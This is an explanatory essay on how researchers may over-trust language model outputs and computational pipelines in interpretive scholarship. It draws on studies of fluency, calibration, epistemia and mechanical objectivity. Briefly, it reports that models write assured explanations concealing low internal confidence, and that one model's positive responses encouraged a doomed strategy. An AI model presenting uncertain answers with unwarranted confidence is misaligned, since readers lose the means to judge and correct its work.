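# Epistemic outsourcing in research with language models

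## What epistemic outsourcing means

Epistemic outsourcing is the practice of using a language model, or a computational procedure that includes one, to settle a research question in place of the researcher's own judgement. The researcher treats the model's output as authoritative, or the procedure as objective, and accepts the result without evaluating it. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict words, and researchers use LLMs to write and analyse text. Outsourcing is most worrying in history, philosophy, literary study and qualitative sociology, where a finding often depends on how the researcher interpreted a source.

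### Origin of the term

Epistemic outsourcing, in the sense used here, means "treating fluent outputs as authoritative and technical pipelines as inherently objective". The term comes from Arno Simons, Michael Zichert and Adrian Wüthrich of Technische Universität Berlin, who used it in a June 2025 preprint, *Large Language Models for History, Philosophy, and Sociology of Science*. They surveyed what the models could do for their field and argued that anyone who meets LLM output in research needs LLM literacy, meaning enough knowledge of how the output was produced to question it as evidence. Without that literacy, they saw a risk of epistemic outsourcing.

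The journal *Studies in History and Philosophy of Science* published a revised version, *Large language models for history, philosophy, and sociology of science*, in March 2026. The passage on literacy, one of the paper's four lessons, still mentions the risk but no longer explains it. The conclusion adds that poor use of the models can promote outsourcing, "smoothing ambiguity and historical specificity behind fluent outputs and opaque pipelines". This describes what happens to the source, whereas the 2025 wording described the researcher's attitude to a result. For example, a model might give one label to a remark that contemporaries could have taken two ways, or replace the particular sense a word had in 1840 with its modern one.

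The revised paper also warns that a complicated pipeline can hide consequential choices even from technically competent users, so beginners are not the only ones who outsource judgements. Both versions survey methods and make recommendations, but neither measures how often researchers outsource a judgement, so evidence on that has to come from other work.

### A question about 1,000 letters

Suppose a historian has 1,000 letters, 500 from each of two scientific circles that corresponded about the same new theory, and wants to know whether both circles criticised the theory equally often. Reading all the letters, at 15 minutes each, would take 250 hours. The historian could instead write a short program that asks a language model whether each letter criticises the theory and counts the answers. By that evening, the historian would have a percentage of critical letters for each circle.

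A generative model, the kind behind ChatGPT, produces those answers one token at a time. Tokens are words or parts of words. The software breaks the prompt (here the instruction and the letter) into tokens, and the model uses them to compute how probable each possible next token is. It adds a likely one to the text, then repeats the process with the longer text until it meets a stopping rule, such as a maximum length. *Generative AI in Sociological Research* (Alvero, Stoltz and colleagues, 2025) briefly explains this loop for sociologists. Developers also train the model to follow instructions and give the kinds of answers people prefer, and many systems can search for documents or write out intermediate steps before they answer. These additions have made the answers far better. Still, the same loop produces the sentence "this letter is sharply critical" and every other sentence, and the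 firm wording does not measure anything in the letter.

The model represents each token as a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called its embedding. Training adjusts the numbers so that items the model treats as similar have embeddings that are close together. In an LLM, the numbers also depend on the surrounding words, so "ether" in a letter about light has a different embedding from "ether" in a letter about surgery. A whole letter can have an embedding too, and a program can then group letters by closeness or fetch those nearest to a query. What closeness represents depends on the training texts and task. Whether it matches the distinction a scholar cares about is, as Simons and colleagues put it, an empirical question. Two letters may be close because both discuss the same theory, even though one attacks it and the other defends it.

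A pipeline is a fixed series of computational steps that turns sources into labels, scores, clusters or summaries. For the letters, it might begin with software that transcribes the scans. A program then splits each letter into passages and keeps those whose embeddings are closest to that of a description of the theory. A model labels each remaining passage "critical" or "not critical". This step is called annotation, or coding in qualitative research. Finally, a script counts a letter as critical if at least one passage has that label, and compares the circles. Although the steps are the same for every letter, somebody decided how many passages to keep, what counts as "critical", and that one critical passage is enough.

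### Why the letters have no answer key

Interpretive researchers make claims about meaning in context, such as what a writer meant by a term or what purpose a remark served in a quarrel. These claims often lack a ground truth, which is an agreed correct answer to score an output against. Some questions about the letters do have one, such as when a letter was written, to whom, and whether it names the theory. But suppose a correspondent calls the theory most ingenious and looks forward to seeing it applied to a case it has so far failed to explain. One historian may read this as courtesy and another as a polite refusal to be convinced, and both can cite other letters in support.

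Simons and colleagues trace this kind of ambiguity to both the texts and the frameworks that scholars bring to them. Scholars' disagreement about concepts such as "research topic" or "conceptual change" tends to show as soon as someone tries to turn them into labels. Annotators can record part of the disagreement, for example by giving a passage several labels or adding a confidence score, but much of it is hard to record this way.

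Some readings are still better than others. A reader who mistakes a sentence quoted from an opponent for the writer's own opinion has made an error, and anyone can confirm this by checking the letter. But readings can't be checked the way dates can. With a list of correct dates, the historian can score the model and learn its error rate. There is no such list for the ingenious-theory letter, so a reading is only as good as the reasons somebody can give for it. If nobody has formed those reasons, a critic has nothing to examine.

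The expert's contribution is to form the judgments, and much of that work comes before any letter is labeled. The historian has to choose the categories, deciding for example whether doubt about a single experiment, or mockery without an argument, counts as criticism of the theory. The historian also has to weigh the sources. If an heir burned the second circle's angrier letters, equal percentages among the surviving letters would be weak evidence of how often its members complained. Context matters too, since a junior member writing to a patron may have been able to dissent only by asking a question. Simons and colleagues likewise leave the researcher to decide what to represent and how to make a category workable, even when a model does the extracting.

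Their preprint describes how a general-purpose model may summarise a nineteenth-century scientific text fluently but misrepresent its concepts because the historical vocabulary is unfamiliar. Models have improved a great deal since mid-2025, and a stronger one should make that mistake less often, but it would still need to be told about the heir.

### Two beliefs and an omission

The 2025 definition combines two beliefs. The first is that the model's output is authoritative, so the historian accepts that a letter is critical because the model labelled it critical and gave a well-written explanation. The second is that the procedure is objective, so the historian assumes that a difference between the circles cannot reflect anyone's opinion because the same steps ran on all 1,000 letters. The word "outsourcing" also implies that the historian never forms a view of whether the label or the difference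 is right.

A person can hold either belief without the other. A historian who would never take a chatbot's word about a single letter may trust a table of 1,000 labels precisely because no person was involved in making it. But a rule can skew the results even when a computer applies it evenly. One such rule counts a letter as critical if any of its passages is labelled critical. If each passage has a one-in-ten chance of that label, independently of the rest, a letter with two passages counts as critical 19 per cent of the time and a letter with five passages 41 per cent of the time. A circle that wrote longer letters would therefore look more hostile than the other circle, even if its passages were no more critical.

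The omission determines whether outsourcing has taken place. A historian who thinks highly of the model but still reads a good sample of the letters, questions the labels and redraws the category is not outsourcing. Another may profess to distrust every LLM but, short of time, publish the table without checking it. For readers of the article, that historian has treated the output as authoritative. What researchers do with a result is therefore better evidence of the two beliefs than their stated attitudes.

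How much judgement a result requires depends on how it is used. Simons and colleagues distinguish exploratory use, in which an output is a proposal that prompts further reading, from justificatory use, in which it forms part of the evidence for a claim. They ask for much stricter validation in justificatory use, whereas a bad label in exploratory use may waste an afternoon. Researchers can easily begin outsourcing when an exploratory output becomes evidence without anyone deciding that it should. For example, the historian asks for a first impression of the two circles, and six months later that impression appears as a sentence in the article.

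*AI Sprints* (2025), which proposes a method for research in collaboration with LLMs, uses the related term "cognitive delegation" for researchers offloading interpretive judgement to the model and accepting its framings uncritically. In a first-hand case from the paper, the model's positive responses encouraged the author to persist with a strategy that proved unworkable. This is one person's recollection, but it shows that researchers can give up judgement about the direction of a project as well as the reading of a text.

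### Error, delegation and misconduct

A researcher can outsource a judgement even when the model gets it right. Suppose a panel of specialists would, after discussion, endorse all 1,000 labels. The percentage the historian printed unexamined is then true, but the historian cannot tell a reviewer why teasing counted as criticism in one circle and as friendliness in the other, and has no grounds for expecting the labels to hold up on a third circle's letters. By contrast, a historian who accepts a wrong label after careful reading, for stated reasons, has made an ordinary mistake that colleagues can find and correct. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026), a paper on the use of AI in scholarship, likewise identifies the central risk as plausible output replacing the researcher's own understanding and justification. It builds on a 2024 article by Messeri and Crockett about "illusions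 of understanding", in which researchers who work with AI believe they understand more than they do.

Historians have long relied on transcribers and research assistants, so handing over work is not in itself the problem. In *How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?* (Binz, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025), one group of contributors likens LLMs to knowledgeable assistants who make mistakes. They argue that existing norms are enough, since these already require authors to check what they receive from any source and to remain responsible for it. In the same article, Bender, Bergstrom and West object that people are poorly placed to evaluate LLM-generated text because they cannot help making sense of it.

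Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, distinguishes reliance from surrender more exactly. Under the view Lange calls AI preemptionism, the output of a system shown to be reliable should replace the user's own reasons. Lange rejects this in favor of a "total evidence" view, under which the user weighs the output as one reason among others.

How far the historian can test the model's work on the letters depends on the task. Suppose the historian compares the model's transcription of the dates with the scans for 100 letters picked at random and finds no errors. The true error rate is then below about 3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, and it is reasonable to let the model transcribe the dates in the other 900. The historian can decide whether a 3 per cent error rate would matter. The historian cannot test a decision about what counts as criticism in this way until somebody has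 decided what belongs in that category, which is the judgement at issue.

Outsourcing also differs from misconduct, which usually means fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, committed intentionally or recklessly. The historian may name the model, publish the prompt and sincerely believe the result. Readers can learn from a disclosure statement that researchers used a model, but not whether anyone judged its output. *When disclosure rules are not enough* therefore proposes examining not only whether researchers used a model but also how its outputs entered their judgement.

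### How much researchers use the models

Alvero, Stoltz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 433 authors from 50 sociology journals. About a third used generative AI in their research at least weekly, mostly for help with writing. Their preprint gives the details of the survey, which ran from January to June 2025. Among computational scholars, 21.9 per cent used the tools for analysis, compared with 13.6 per cent of the others, though the margins of error overlap. Much of the computational group's use for analysis was writing and debugging code. Only 4.5 per cent of all respondents agreed that the outputs can be trusted.

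That last figure is weak evidence that outsourcing is rare among sociologists, because the question concerned trust in general and nobody observed what respondents did with particular outputs. Response rates were also low, at about 24 per cent for the computational sample and 11 per cent for the general one.

Ma, Dedema and Cox (2026), in *A dancing bear, a colleague, or a sharpened toolbox?*, surveyed 76 digital humanities scholars and interviewed 15. Many valued the efficiency of language models, while others worried about the effects on intellectual labour and the values of their discipline.

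Anthropic, which sells AI tools, surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March 2026 for *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026). Of these, 81 per cent had used generative AI in research, and 20 per cent regularly used coding agents, programs that can take an idea and a dataset, write and run an analysis, interpret the output and try again. Anthropic recruited respondents by offering access to its model Claude, so the sample probably over-represents people curious about AI. Only a third of those who used AI had ever drafted prose with it. The most common use was generating code, reported by 97 per cent of those who used coding agents and 77 per cent of other AI users. Readers of a finished article may see only the table that the code produced.

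## Why fluent text is taken as authoritative

A historian asks a language model about one of the 1,000 letters. The reply is that the letter's praise is ironic, its closing question is a veiled objection, and its writer is sparing a friend's feelings. The reply reads as if someone who knows the period wrote it, and the historian may be inclined to believe it before opening the letter. That inclination comes partly from how people read any text.

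### Ease of reading as a cue to truth

In psychology, processing fluency is the ease with which a person takes in information. One theory holds that people treat this ease as a sign that a statement is true. *Processing of veracity cues* describes an early test by Reber and Schwarz, who showed people true and false statements in either black or yellow ink on a white background. Participants judged the harder-to-read yellow statements true at about the chance rate, but judged the black ones true more often than chance, regardless of whether they were true.

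Later tests of colour contrast have had mixed results. In *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) report two online studies in which people read high-contrast statements faster but did not believe them more. When Aktepe and Heck pooled their data with published studies, the effect looked less robust than psychologists had thought.

The evidence on repetition is much stronger. People process a repeated statement more easily and rate it as truer. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. In a typical study, people read statements whose truth they are unlikely to know, then rate the truth of a mixture of those statements and new ones. After a correction for the inflated results of small studies, repeated statements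 scored 0.37 standard deviations higher than new ones. If ratings follow a bell curve, a repeated statement would be rated truer than a new one about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if repetition had no effect.

Fluency is the leading explanation, but repetition may also strengthen the links in memory between the ideas in a statement, making it seem more coherent. These experiments vary how often people see a sentence, so they are only indirect evidence about well-written sentences.

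*Information Easiness Affects Non-experts’ Evaluation of Scientific Claims* (Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler, 2021) reviews several experiments on science writing. In one, lay readers saw arguments about medical questions, written either with many technical terms or with familiar words in their place. Readers of the easy versions agreed more with the claims, had more confidence in their own verdict and felt less need to ask an expert. Other experiments found an effect of easy wording even when the source was obviously not credible. The paper's own study tested 43 students who firmly believed that humans cause climate change. Easy wording had an effect only when the text supported that belief. The study is small, but it suggests that a historian may be more easily persuaded by fluent text when it supports what they already suspect.

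Like ease of reading, a scientific style can earn a text trust. Jonas, Kerwer and colleagues (2023), in *Indicators of trustworthiness in lay-friendly research summaries*, gave 1,467 lay readers short summaries and varied easiness and scientific style separately. A more scientific style made both the text and its author seem more trustworthy, while easiness made no difference.

*From complexity to clarity* (Markowitz, 2024) compared scientists' lay summaries for a journal with simpler ones written by GPT-4. In an experiment with 274 people, the simpler summaries made the scientists seem more credible and trustworthy but less intelligent. The design made an effect of style easier to find, because Markowitz picked the five pairs of summaries that differed most in their use of common words and asked participants to judge by the writing.

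Readers therefore seem to respond to plain wording in some settings and to a scholarly style in others. A model can write either way on request, and often combines the two in short, clear sentences that use the field's vocabulary correctly. Most people in these experiments were reading outside their own field. A specialist in the letters knows more, but is closer to a lay reader when the model explains the mathematics that the letter-writers were arguing about.

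### When good prose took knowledge to write

Trusting a text that is easy to read is often reasonable. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* points out that a coherent argument is easier to follow than an incoherent one, so some of the ease comes from qualities that bear on truth. Clear writing also used to take more study. Anyone who wanted to write three lucid pages on how chemists received a theory in 1840 usually had to read a good deal of chemistry from around that time. Charlatans could write well too, but people with nothing to say found it harder.

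Good writing is evidence that an author knows a topic only if people who know it write well about it more often than people who don't. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all accounts of a topic come from people who know it, and that 80 per cent of their accounts are well written, compared with 20 per cent of the rest. A reader of a well-written account can then be 80 per cent sure that its author knows the topic. If everyone instead uses a model that makes 95 per cent of accounts well written, whether or not the author knows the topic, good writing is no longer evidence of knowledge and the reader can be only 50 per cent sure.

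*Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Kusumegi, Yang et al., 2025), published in *Science*, analysed about two million preprints from three repositories and used statistical traces in the wording to estimate which authors had started writing with LLMs. Among papers without those traces, more complex language went with a higher chance of later publication in a peer-reviewed venue, which the study used as a proxy for quality. Among papers with the traces, more complex language went with a lower chance. Such detection makes mistakes, and publication is a rough measure of merit, but the result suggests that sophisticated prose is now a less reliable sign of careful work for editors than it used to be.

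Kusumegi and colleagues also found benefits. Authors posted more papers after adopting the models, and the increase was especially large among those who probably spoke English as a second language. Polished English had always been an unfair signal of quality, because it also reflected where the writer grew up.

Readers may eventually stop treating fluency as a sign of truth. Ye and colleagues cite work in which the repetition effect reversed once participants learned to associate fluency with falsehood. But a historian who uses a good model will not learn that association, because most of the model's fluent paragraphs will be right.

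### Confidence the reader does not see

A language model generates likely words whether or not its training texts or the prompt contain what it needs to answer correctly, so its prose stays fluent even when the answer is poor. The model does compute probabilities that bear on the answer's reliability. When it answers a multiple-choice question with "B", it has assigned a probability to each option, and B's might be 0.95 or 0.40, but the explanation that follows can sound the same in both cases.

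*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) measured how much of this information reaches the reader. The 301 participants, recruited online in the United States, each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from ten school and professional subjects, and a small version of GPT-4o gave short answers to trivia questions.

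For the multiple-choice questions, model confidence was the probability of the chosen letter divided by the total probability of all four letters. For trivia, the researchers showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and recorded the probability of "true". Human confidence was a participant's estimate of the chance that the answer was right, based on the explanation alone.

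Steyvers and colleagues compared the two kinds of confidence using calibration error and discrimination. Calibration error measures how far confidence is from accuracy. To calculate it, they grouped answers by confidence, took the difference between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and averaged the differences, giving larger groups more weight. If a reader is 90 per cent confident about a group of answers and 60 per cent of them are right, the error for that group is 0.30. Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

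| Model and questions | Discrimination by the model's own confidence | Discrimination by readers of its explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o (small version), trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Readers of the ordinary explanations did only a little better than guessing. They were also badly calibrated, with an error of about 0.29 for GPT-3.5. The error of model confidence was much lower for all three models, and this difference is called the calibration gap. On the multiple-choice questions, readers were mainly overconfident. Those who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a subject did no better, although nobody tested their actual knowledge.

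The choice of questions probably made the overconfidence look worse. To cover the whole range of model confidence, the researchers included many more questions that the models found hard than a random sample would have. GPT-3.5 answered only 55 per cent of its questions correctly and PaLM 2 50 per cent, so participants who expected a chatbot's usual performance would have rated these answers too highly. Participants' difficulty in telling right answers from wrong ones needs another explanation, because someone who overrates every answer can still rate the right ones higher.

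A second experiment used prompts to make the model's explanations sound sure, somewhat sure or unsure, at three lengths. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the shortest version, about nine words, gave only the answer and the degree of certainty. Longer explanations raised readers' confidence but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Average discrimination between right and wrong answers was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the nine-word versions, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

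Wording also had a strong effect, with readers giving much lower estimates after "I am not sure" than after "I am sure". To test whether honest wording would help, Steyvers and colleagues reanalysed only the responses in which the expressed certainty happened to match the model's internal confidence. Among these, both gaps narrowed for all three models, though readers generally remained less well calibrated than the models. This result is a simulation, since no participant used a system that matched its wording to its confidence throughout. Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because people who learned that an answer was doubtful seldom knew a better one. A historian is in a stronger position, because they can read the letter when a label signals doubt.

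The study's measurements of particular models are now mainly of historical interest. Current models would answer far more of these questions correctly, which alone would reduce readers' overconfidence. Readers who are 85 per cent sure of a model's answers are overconfident if it is right 55 per cent of the time, but would be underconfident if it were right 95 per cent of the time. The finding about length should remain relevant for longer, because it concerns how readers respond to longer text.

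However, all the questions had an answer key. The ingenious-theory letter has no answer key, so if a model gives "critical" a probability of 0.7, that number can't be the chance of matching an agreed answer.

Steyvers and colleagues offer two conjectures about why a model with useful internal confidence would write explanations that conceal it. The first is that people tend to prefer long and detailed answers, so training on their preferences may reward persuasiveness. The second is that once the model has produced an answer, the most likely continuation is text that supports it.

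Researchers could measure the same problem in their own work. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025), a paper on social simulations in which LLMs play people, proposes a score equal to 1 minus raters' discrimination between valid and invalid simulated decisions when they judge by plausibility. A score of 0.5 means that plausibility carries no information about validity, and a higher score means that it misleads raters. The participants in the Steyvers study would score about 0.4. The paper also suggests that subject experts who know little about simulation may be especially easy to fool, because they look for realistic characters. Testing this hypothesis would require an independent way to decide which decisions are valid.

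### The competence effect

Researchers usually work with a model for weeks, which changes what they expect from it. In *AI Sprints*, David Berry uses the term "competence effect" for when a chatbot's confident, positive manner hides its lack of an ability.

Berry contrasts the belief that an LLM understands its subject with the ELIZA effect. ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s chatbot, used a small set of rules to turn what people typed into replies, often in the manner of a therapist. Users credited it with understanding and emotional insight, but to do so they had to overlook its repetition and obvious mistakes. With an LLM, the evidence seems to support the user's belief, because the analysis reads plausibly, the citations look right and the interpretation seems insightful. Each good answer strengthens that belief.

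Berry's own failed programming strategy began this way. Earlier prompts had succeeded with simpler tasks, so Berry assumed that the model could also extract information from complicated, partly structured documents. The same inference is usually sound with human colleagues, since someone who can explain a difficult letter can almost certainly copy out its date. A model's abilities are less even, so success at one task is a poorer guide to the next. Berry's code at least failed visibly, whereas if the historian moves from asking the model for dates to asking it about irony, no crash will reveal a wrong answer.

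Berry's program, at about 1,000 lines, was small compared with what coding agents handle in 2026. Better models also make the researcher's assumption correct more often. The competence effect is a mistake only when the model lacks the ability, which is hard for the historian to detect because the model's writing may read the same either way.

### Clarity and the end of inquiry

A persuasive paragraph does harm mainly when it leads the historian to stop reading. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2021) argues in *The Seductions of Clarity* that because nobody can investigate everything fully, people often stop when a matter feels clear. The feeling of clarity normally accompanies understanding, which makes it easier to categorize things, see connections, and produce and share explanations. It is therefore a sensible signal to stop, but anyone who can produce the feeling without the understanding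 can make people stop too soon.

Nguyen has manipulators in mind, and the main examples are conspiracy theories and the simple numerical targets of bureaucracies. Both make the world easy to sort and explain, and their designers can aim for that ease without having to be accurate. If people prefer answers that make things feel clear, training an LLM on their preferences could have a similar result without anyone intending to manipulate.

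Suppose the model sorts the letter-writers into loyalists, sceptics and opportunists. The historian can quickly classify almost any letter and easily explain the scheme to a colleague. That ease feels like understanding, and a correspondent who changed his mind twice in 1843 starts to look like an exception instead of a reason to doubt the scheme.

The best experimental support for Nguyen's account in this setting is that lay readers of easy science texts felt less need to consult an expert. They had understood the text and wrongly concluded that they could also judge the claim. Still, clear writing often does help readers understand. In another of Markowitz's experiments, participants understood the research better after reading GPT-4's simple summaries than after reading the scientists' own. Making models write obscurely would lose that benefit, and given what Jonas and colleagues found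 about scientific style, readers might trust the obscure text even more.

### Epistemia

In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) introduce the term epistemia for the illusion of knowledge that arises when surface plausibility replaces verification. They studied it with news outlets because organisations such as NewsGuard employ experts who rate outlets by written criteria. Six models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, read the home pages of 2,286 outlets and labelled each one reliable or unreliable. The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85 to 97 per cent of the outlets it rated unreliable. They did worse on the reliable outlets, and two models labelled about a third of those unreliable.

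The researchers then removed the home pages and gave the models only the web addresses. On a scale where 1 is perfect, Gemini's score fell from 0.86 to 0.78 and GPT's from 0.79 to 0.77. The models could evidently base much of their verdict on what they had learned about an outlet in training, without reading anything it had published that day.

To compare models directly with people, Loru and colleagues had 50 lay participants and a set of agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash follow the same procedure. Each participant and agent chose and ranked five of six criteria, looked at an outlet's home page and up to two articles, and gave a verdict on the outlet. The researchers conclude that models rely on word associations and statistical patterns, whereas people deliberate.

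Their evidence for the human side of that contrast is thin. The lay participants' verdicts showed no meaningful agreement with NewsGuard's. In this experiment, the participants also relied more on style than the agents did, giving more weight to professional writing and emotive language. The agents ranked transparency about ownership among their top three criteria, as a professional fact-checker might. People, like machines, also judge newspapers by their reputation.

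Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue more broadly that language models cannot form beliefs or judge. They describe text generation as a random walk through a network of tokens, and argue that models lack what people have in seven areas: perception, parsing situations, experience, motivation, causal reasoning, monitoring one's own uncertainty, and values. They argue that epistemia results from this design, persists when the answers are accurate, and becomes more dangerous as the systems become more persuasive.

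The models in the Steyvers study, all of them old by now, had internal probabilities that separated right answers from wrong ones much better than chance. This makes it hard to defend the claim by Quattrociocchi and colleagues that LLMs "lack metacognition entirely" and cannot track their own reliability. The probabilities may not amount to self-monitoring in the human sense, but they are information about reliability, and software can use them. The argument that a model must always produce an output is also weak, since "I don't know" is an output.

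Describing a language model as a random walk between words doesn't settle whether it thinks. Each step depends on all the text so far, through a computation that the description leaves open, and a person typing could be described the same way. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also argue that search and other tools make models more convincing without making them more knowledgeable. A coding agent counts against this when it runs its program, reads the error message and corrects the mistake, because it has tested its output against something other than text that sounds right. Models in 2026 also prove long-open mathematical conjectures, and software can check the proofs line by line, so models can do more than imitate the sound of a correct argument.

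A model that labels the letters has no stake in the result and will not have to defend it. *Epistemic Agency in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the related argument that outputs fall short of knowledge partly because they lack "normative commitment", and recommends leaving reflective control of an inquiry to people. That argument would still apply if models became more accurate, but it concerns who is responsible for a claim more than whether the claim is sound.

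Advocates of the term also locate the problem in different places. The December 2025 paper calls epistemia an architectural phenomenon, not a psychological quirk. In *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, a 2026 Scientific American article for a general audience, Quattrociocchi calls it a flaw in how people interpret the models, saying that people mistake plausible language for truth because they tend to trust fluency. The second account fits the evidence on readers better and does not depend on a theory of what models are.

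Whether or not models can judge, a historian's trust in their output should depend on what the historian has checked, and reading a well-written explanation does not count as checking. Suppose that models can judge, and that one of them labels 95 per cent of the 1,000 letters as a panel of specialists would. If the explanations for the 50 wrong labels are as assured as the rest, a historian who reads only the explanations has little chance of finding the errors and is wrong to feel equally sure of every label. Even if models cannot judge, a historian who has compared a model's transcribed dates with the scans has the same kind of reason to trust the dates as people have to trust a thermometer they have checked against known temperatures.

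## Why a pipeline looks objective

People also trust a thermometer because the reading does not depend on who takes it. A visitor from Mexico may find a summer day in Durham cold while the locals find it hot, but all will accept that it was 21°C. A historian can easily trust a table of 1,000 labels in the same way, because the model had no personal ties to either circle and the script treated every letter alike. Scientists hoped for similar impartiality from machines long before they had computers.

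### Taking the observer out

Daston and Galison (1992), in *The Image of Objectivity*, trace that hope through scientific atlases, the illustrated books that taught anatomists, botanists and others what to look for. Eighteenth-century atlas makers were proud of their judgement in choosing or composing an image of a typical organ or plant, and they saw choosing well as the point of the job. In the later nineteenth century, their successors came to see the same choice as a temptation. Their watchword was "Let nature speak for itself", and they turned to self-recording instruments and to photographs, which had the advantage that a camera works without a theory that could bias the image. Daston and Galison call this ideal mechanical objectivity, meaning that scientists follow a routine that leaves as little room as possible for their own judgement.

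Mechanical imaging still required judgement, but at different steps. In 1878 Francis Galton exposed a single photographic plate to the portraits of several criminals, hoping to obtain the typical criminal without an artist's help, but somebody still had to decide which portraits belonged together. With X-rays, a small movement of the tube could make a contour vanish, so Rudolf Grashey's atlas of normal X-rays included striking but healthy variations to help doctors learn for themselves where normal ended. Daston and Galison conclude that atlas makers had passed the judging to their readers, and that the new techniques "shifted rather than eliminated" the suspected sources of subjectivity.

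Porter (1996), in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, argues that experts often choose to give up their judgement because outsiders distrust them. Members of a close-knit group can rely on each other's skill, but people who have to convince strangers need explicit rules and numbers. Porter calls quantification a "technology of distance".

Porter's main example is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and waterways. A 1936 law required the Corps to show that the benefits of a flood-control project exceeded its costs. Electricity companies, railways and rival agencies attacked its figures. When the Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation both wanted to build a dam on the Kings River in California, each calculated the benefits by its own method, and the results contradicted each other. The eventual remedy was a uniform method, which reduced each agency's discretion.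 Yet Porter says that in accountancy, a related profession, the appearance of routine computation conceals many acts of judgement.

A historian who expects a sceptical referee is in a similar position. If the historian writes "I read the letters and the second circle seemed more hostile", the referee may ask why anyone should believe it. A percentage with a described procedure is easier to defend, whether or not it is a better reading.

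### Why scientists trust AI

*Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024) sorts published proposals for using AI in science into four imagined roles. An Oracle searches and summarises the literature, a Surrogate supplies data in place of sources such as human participants, a Quant analyses datasets too large for people, and an Arbiter judges papers and grant proposals. In all four roles, scientists hope AI will make them more productive and less biased.

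The pipeline for the letters is what Messeri and Crockett call a Quant. They cite experiments in which people were more willing to trust AI when a task seemed objective, when human bias was unwelcome or when the workload was heavy. A historian with 250 hours of reading ahead and a reputation for favouring one circle has all three reasons to trust the pipeline.

Messeri and Crockett describe three illusions that such trust can produce:

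- **Explanatory depth:** researchers believe they understand something more deeply than they do. A model might tell with 97 per cent accuracy which circle a letter came from, and the historian might still have no idea why the circles wrote differently.
- **Exploratory breadth:** researchers believe they are considering every testable hypothesis, when they are considering only those that suit AI tools. Counting critical letters is easy for a pipeline. Asking why one critic stopped writing in 1843 is harder, because there are no letters to label.
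- **Objectivity:** researchers believe that a tool has no standpoint, or that it represents all standpoints, when it carries those of its developers and training data.

The illusion of objectivity depends on forgetting how the tool was made. Messeri and Crockett point out that choosing training data and designing the training can involve dozens or even hundreds of judgements. Once the tool exists, these choices "disappear behind the objective sheen of a quantitative model", especially for people who did not build it.

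Messeri and Crockett warn of these illusions but do not measure how many scientists have them. Much of the evidence comes from other settings, such as studies in which people who had searched the internet for explanations overestimated their own knowledge. They expect the risks to persist as AI improves. This is most convincing for the illusion of objectivity, since even a very accurate model has learned from some texts and not others.

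### From letters to named clusters

Suppose the historian decides that "critical" is too crude a category and uses software to sort the letters into groups without specifying what to look for. The historian, or whoever wrote the software, still has to make a choice at every step, though this method seems even more neutral.

The first decision concerns the corpus, the collection of texts to analyse. Taking 500 letters from each circle makes the circles look equally talkative, even if one left 5,000 letters and the other 600. The second concerns digitisation. Software can transcribe the scans, but somebody decides whether to modernise the spelling, what to do with illegible pages and whether to keep deleted words. If a correspondent wrote "absurd", crossed it out and put "ingenious", a transcription without the deleted words omits the best evidence of what he thought.

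The next step is to compute embeddings, either for whole letters or for single passages. With whole-letter embeddings, a letter with three pages of family news and two lines about the theory will probably end up near other letters about family news.

The historian must also choose an embedding model, and with it a definition of similarity. Developers usually train such a model on pairs of texts, moving the embeddings of some pairs closer together and others further apart. SPECTER's developers, who were building a model for scientific papers, used citations instead of hand labels as a sign that two papers were similar. But scientists also cite papers out of convention, loyalty or a wish to impress. Simons and colleagues therefore warn that distances between SPECTER embeddings may reflect scholarly norms, social ties and rhetoric as well as ideas. Some researchers measure a paper's novelty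 by its distance from earlier papers. If they use SPECTER, a paper with familiar ideas could seem novel because it is worded like the work of a group that others seldom cite.

A clustering program then groups the embeddings. BERTopic, a popular topic-finding tool, first compresses them and then looks for dense groups. Simons and colleagues note that its results are sensitive to the settings for both steps. BERTopic also assumes that each document has one dominant topic, so a letter that praises the mathematics and ridicules the experiments has to go in one group.

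Finally, the historian, or a model writing the headings, names the clusters. A cluster in which "doubt", "proof" and "experiment" are common might contain attacks on the theory or friendly advice about how to test it. If the name is "scepticism", readers of the article will assume that the people who wrote the texts in it were sceptics.

### "Theory" and "Planck"

Simons and colleagues describe a 2022 study in which Kleymann and colleagues collected uses of the word "theory" from nearly 4,000 digital humanities articles. They gave each use its own embedding, based on the surrounding words, and clustered the embeddings to look for different senses of the word. The clusters mostly reflected syntax, the way the word fitted into its sentence.

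In *Meaning at the Planck scale?* (2024), Arno Simons applied the same general approach to the word "Planck", which can refer to a physicist, a constant or a space telescope, among other things. Simons labelled about 4,000 uses by hand, some 2,900 from physics papers and the rest from Wikipedia articles on physics. The clusters matched the expected senses reasonably well. Models with extra training on physics texts seemed to separate some senses more clearly than general models did.

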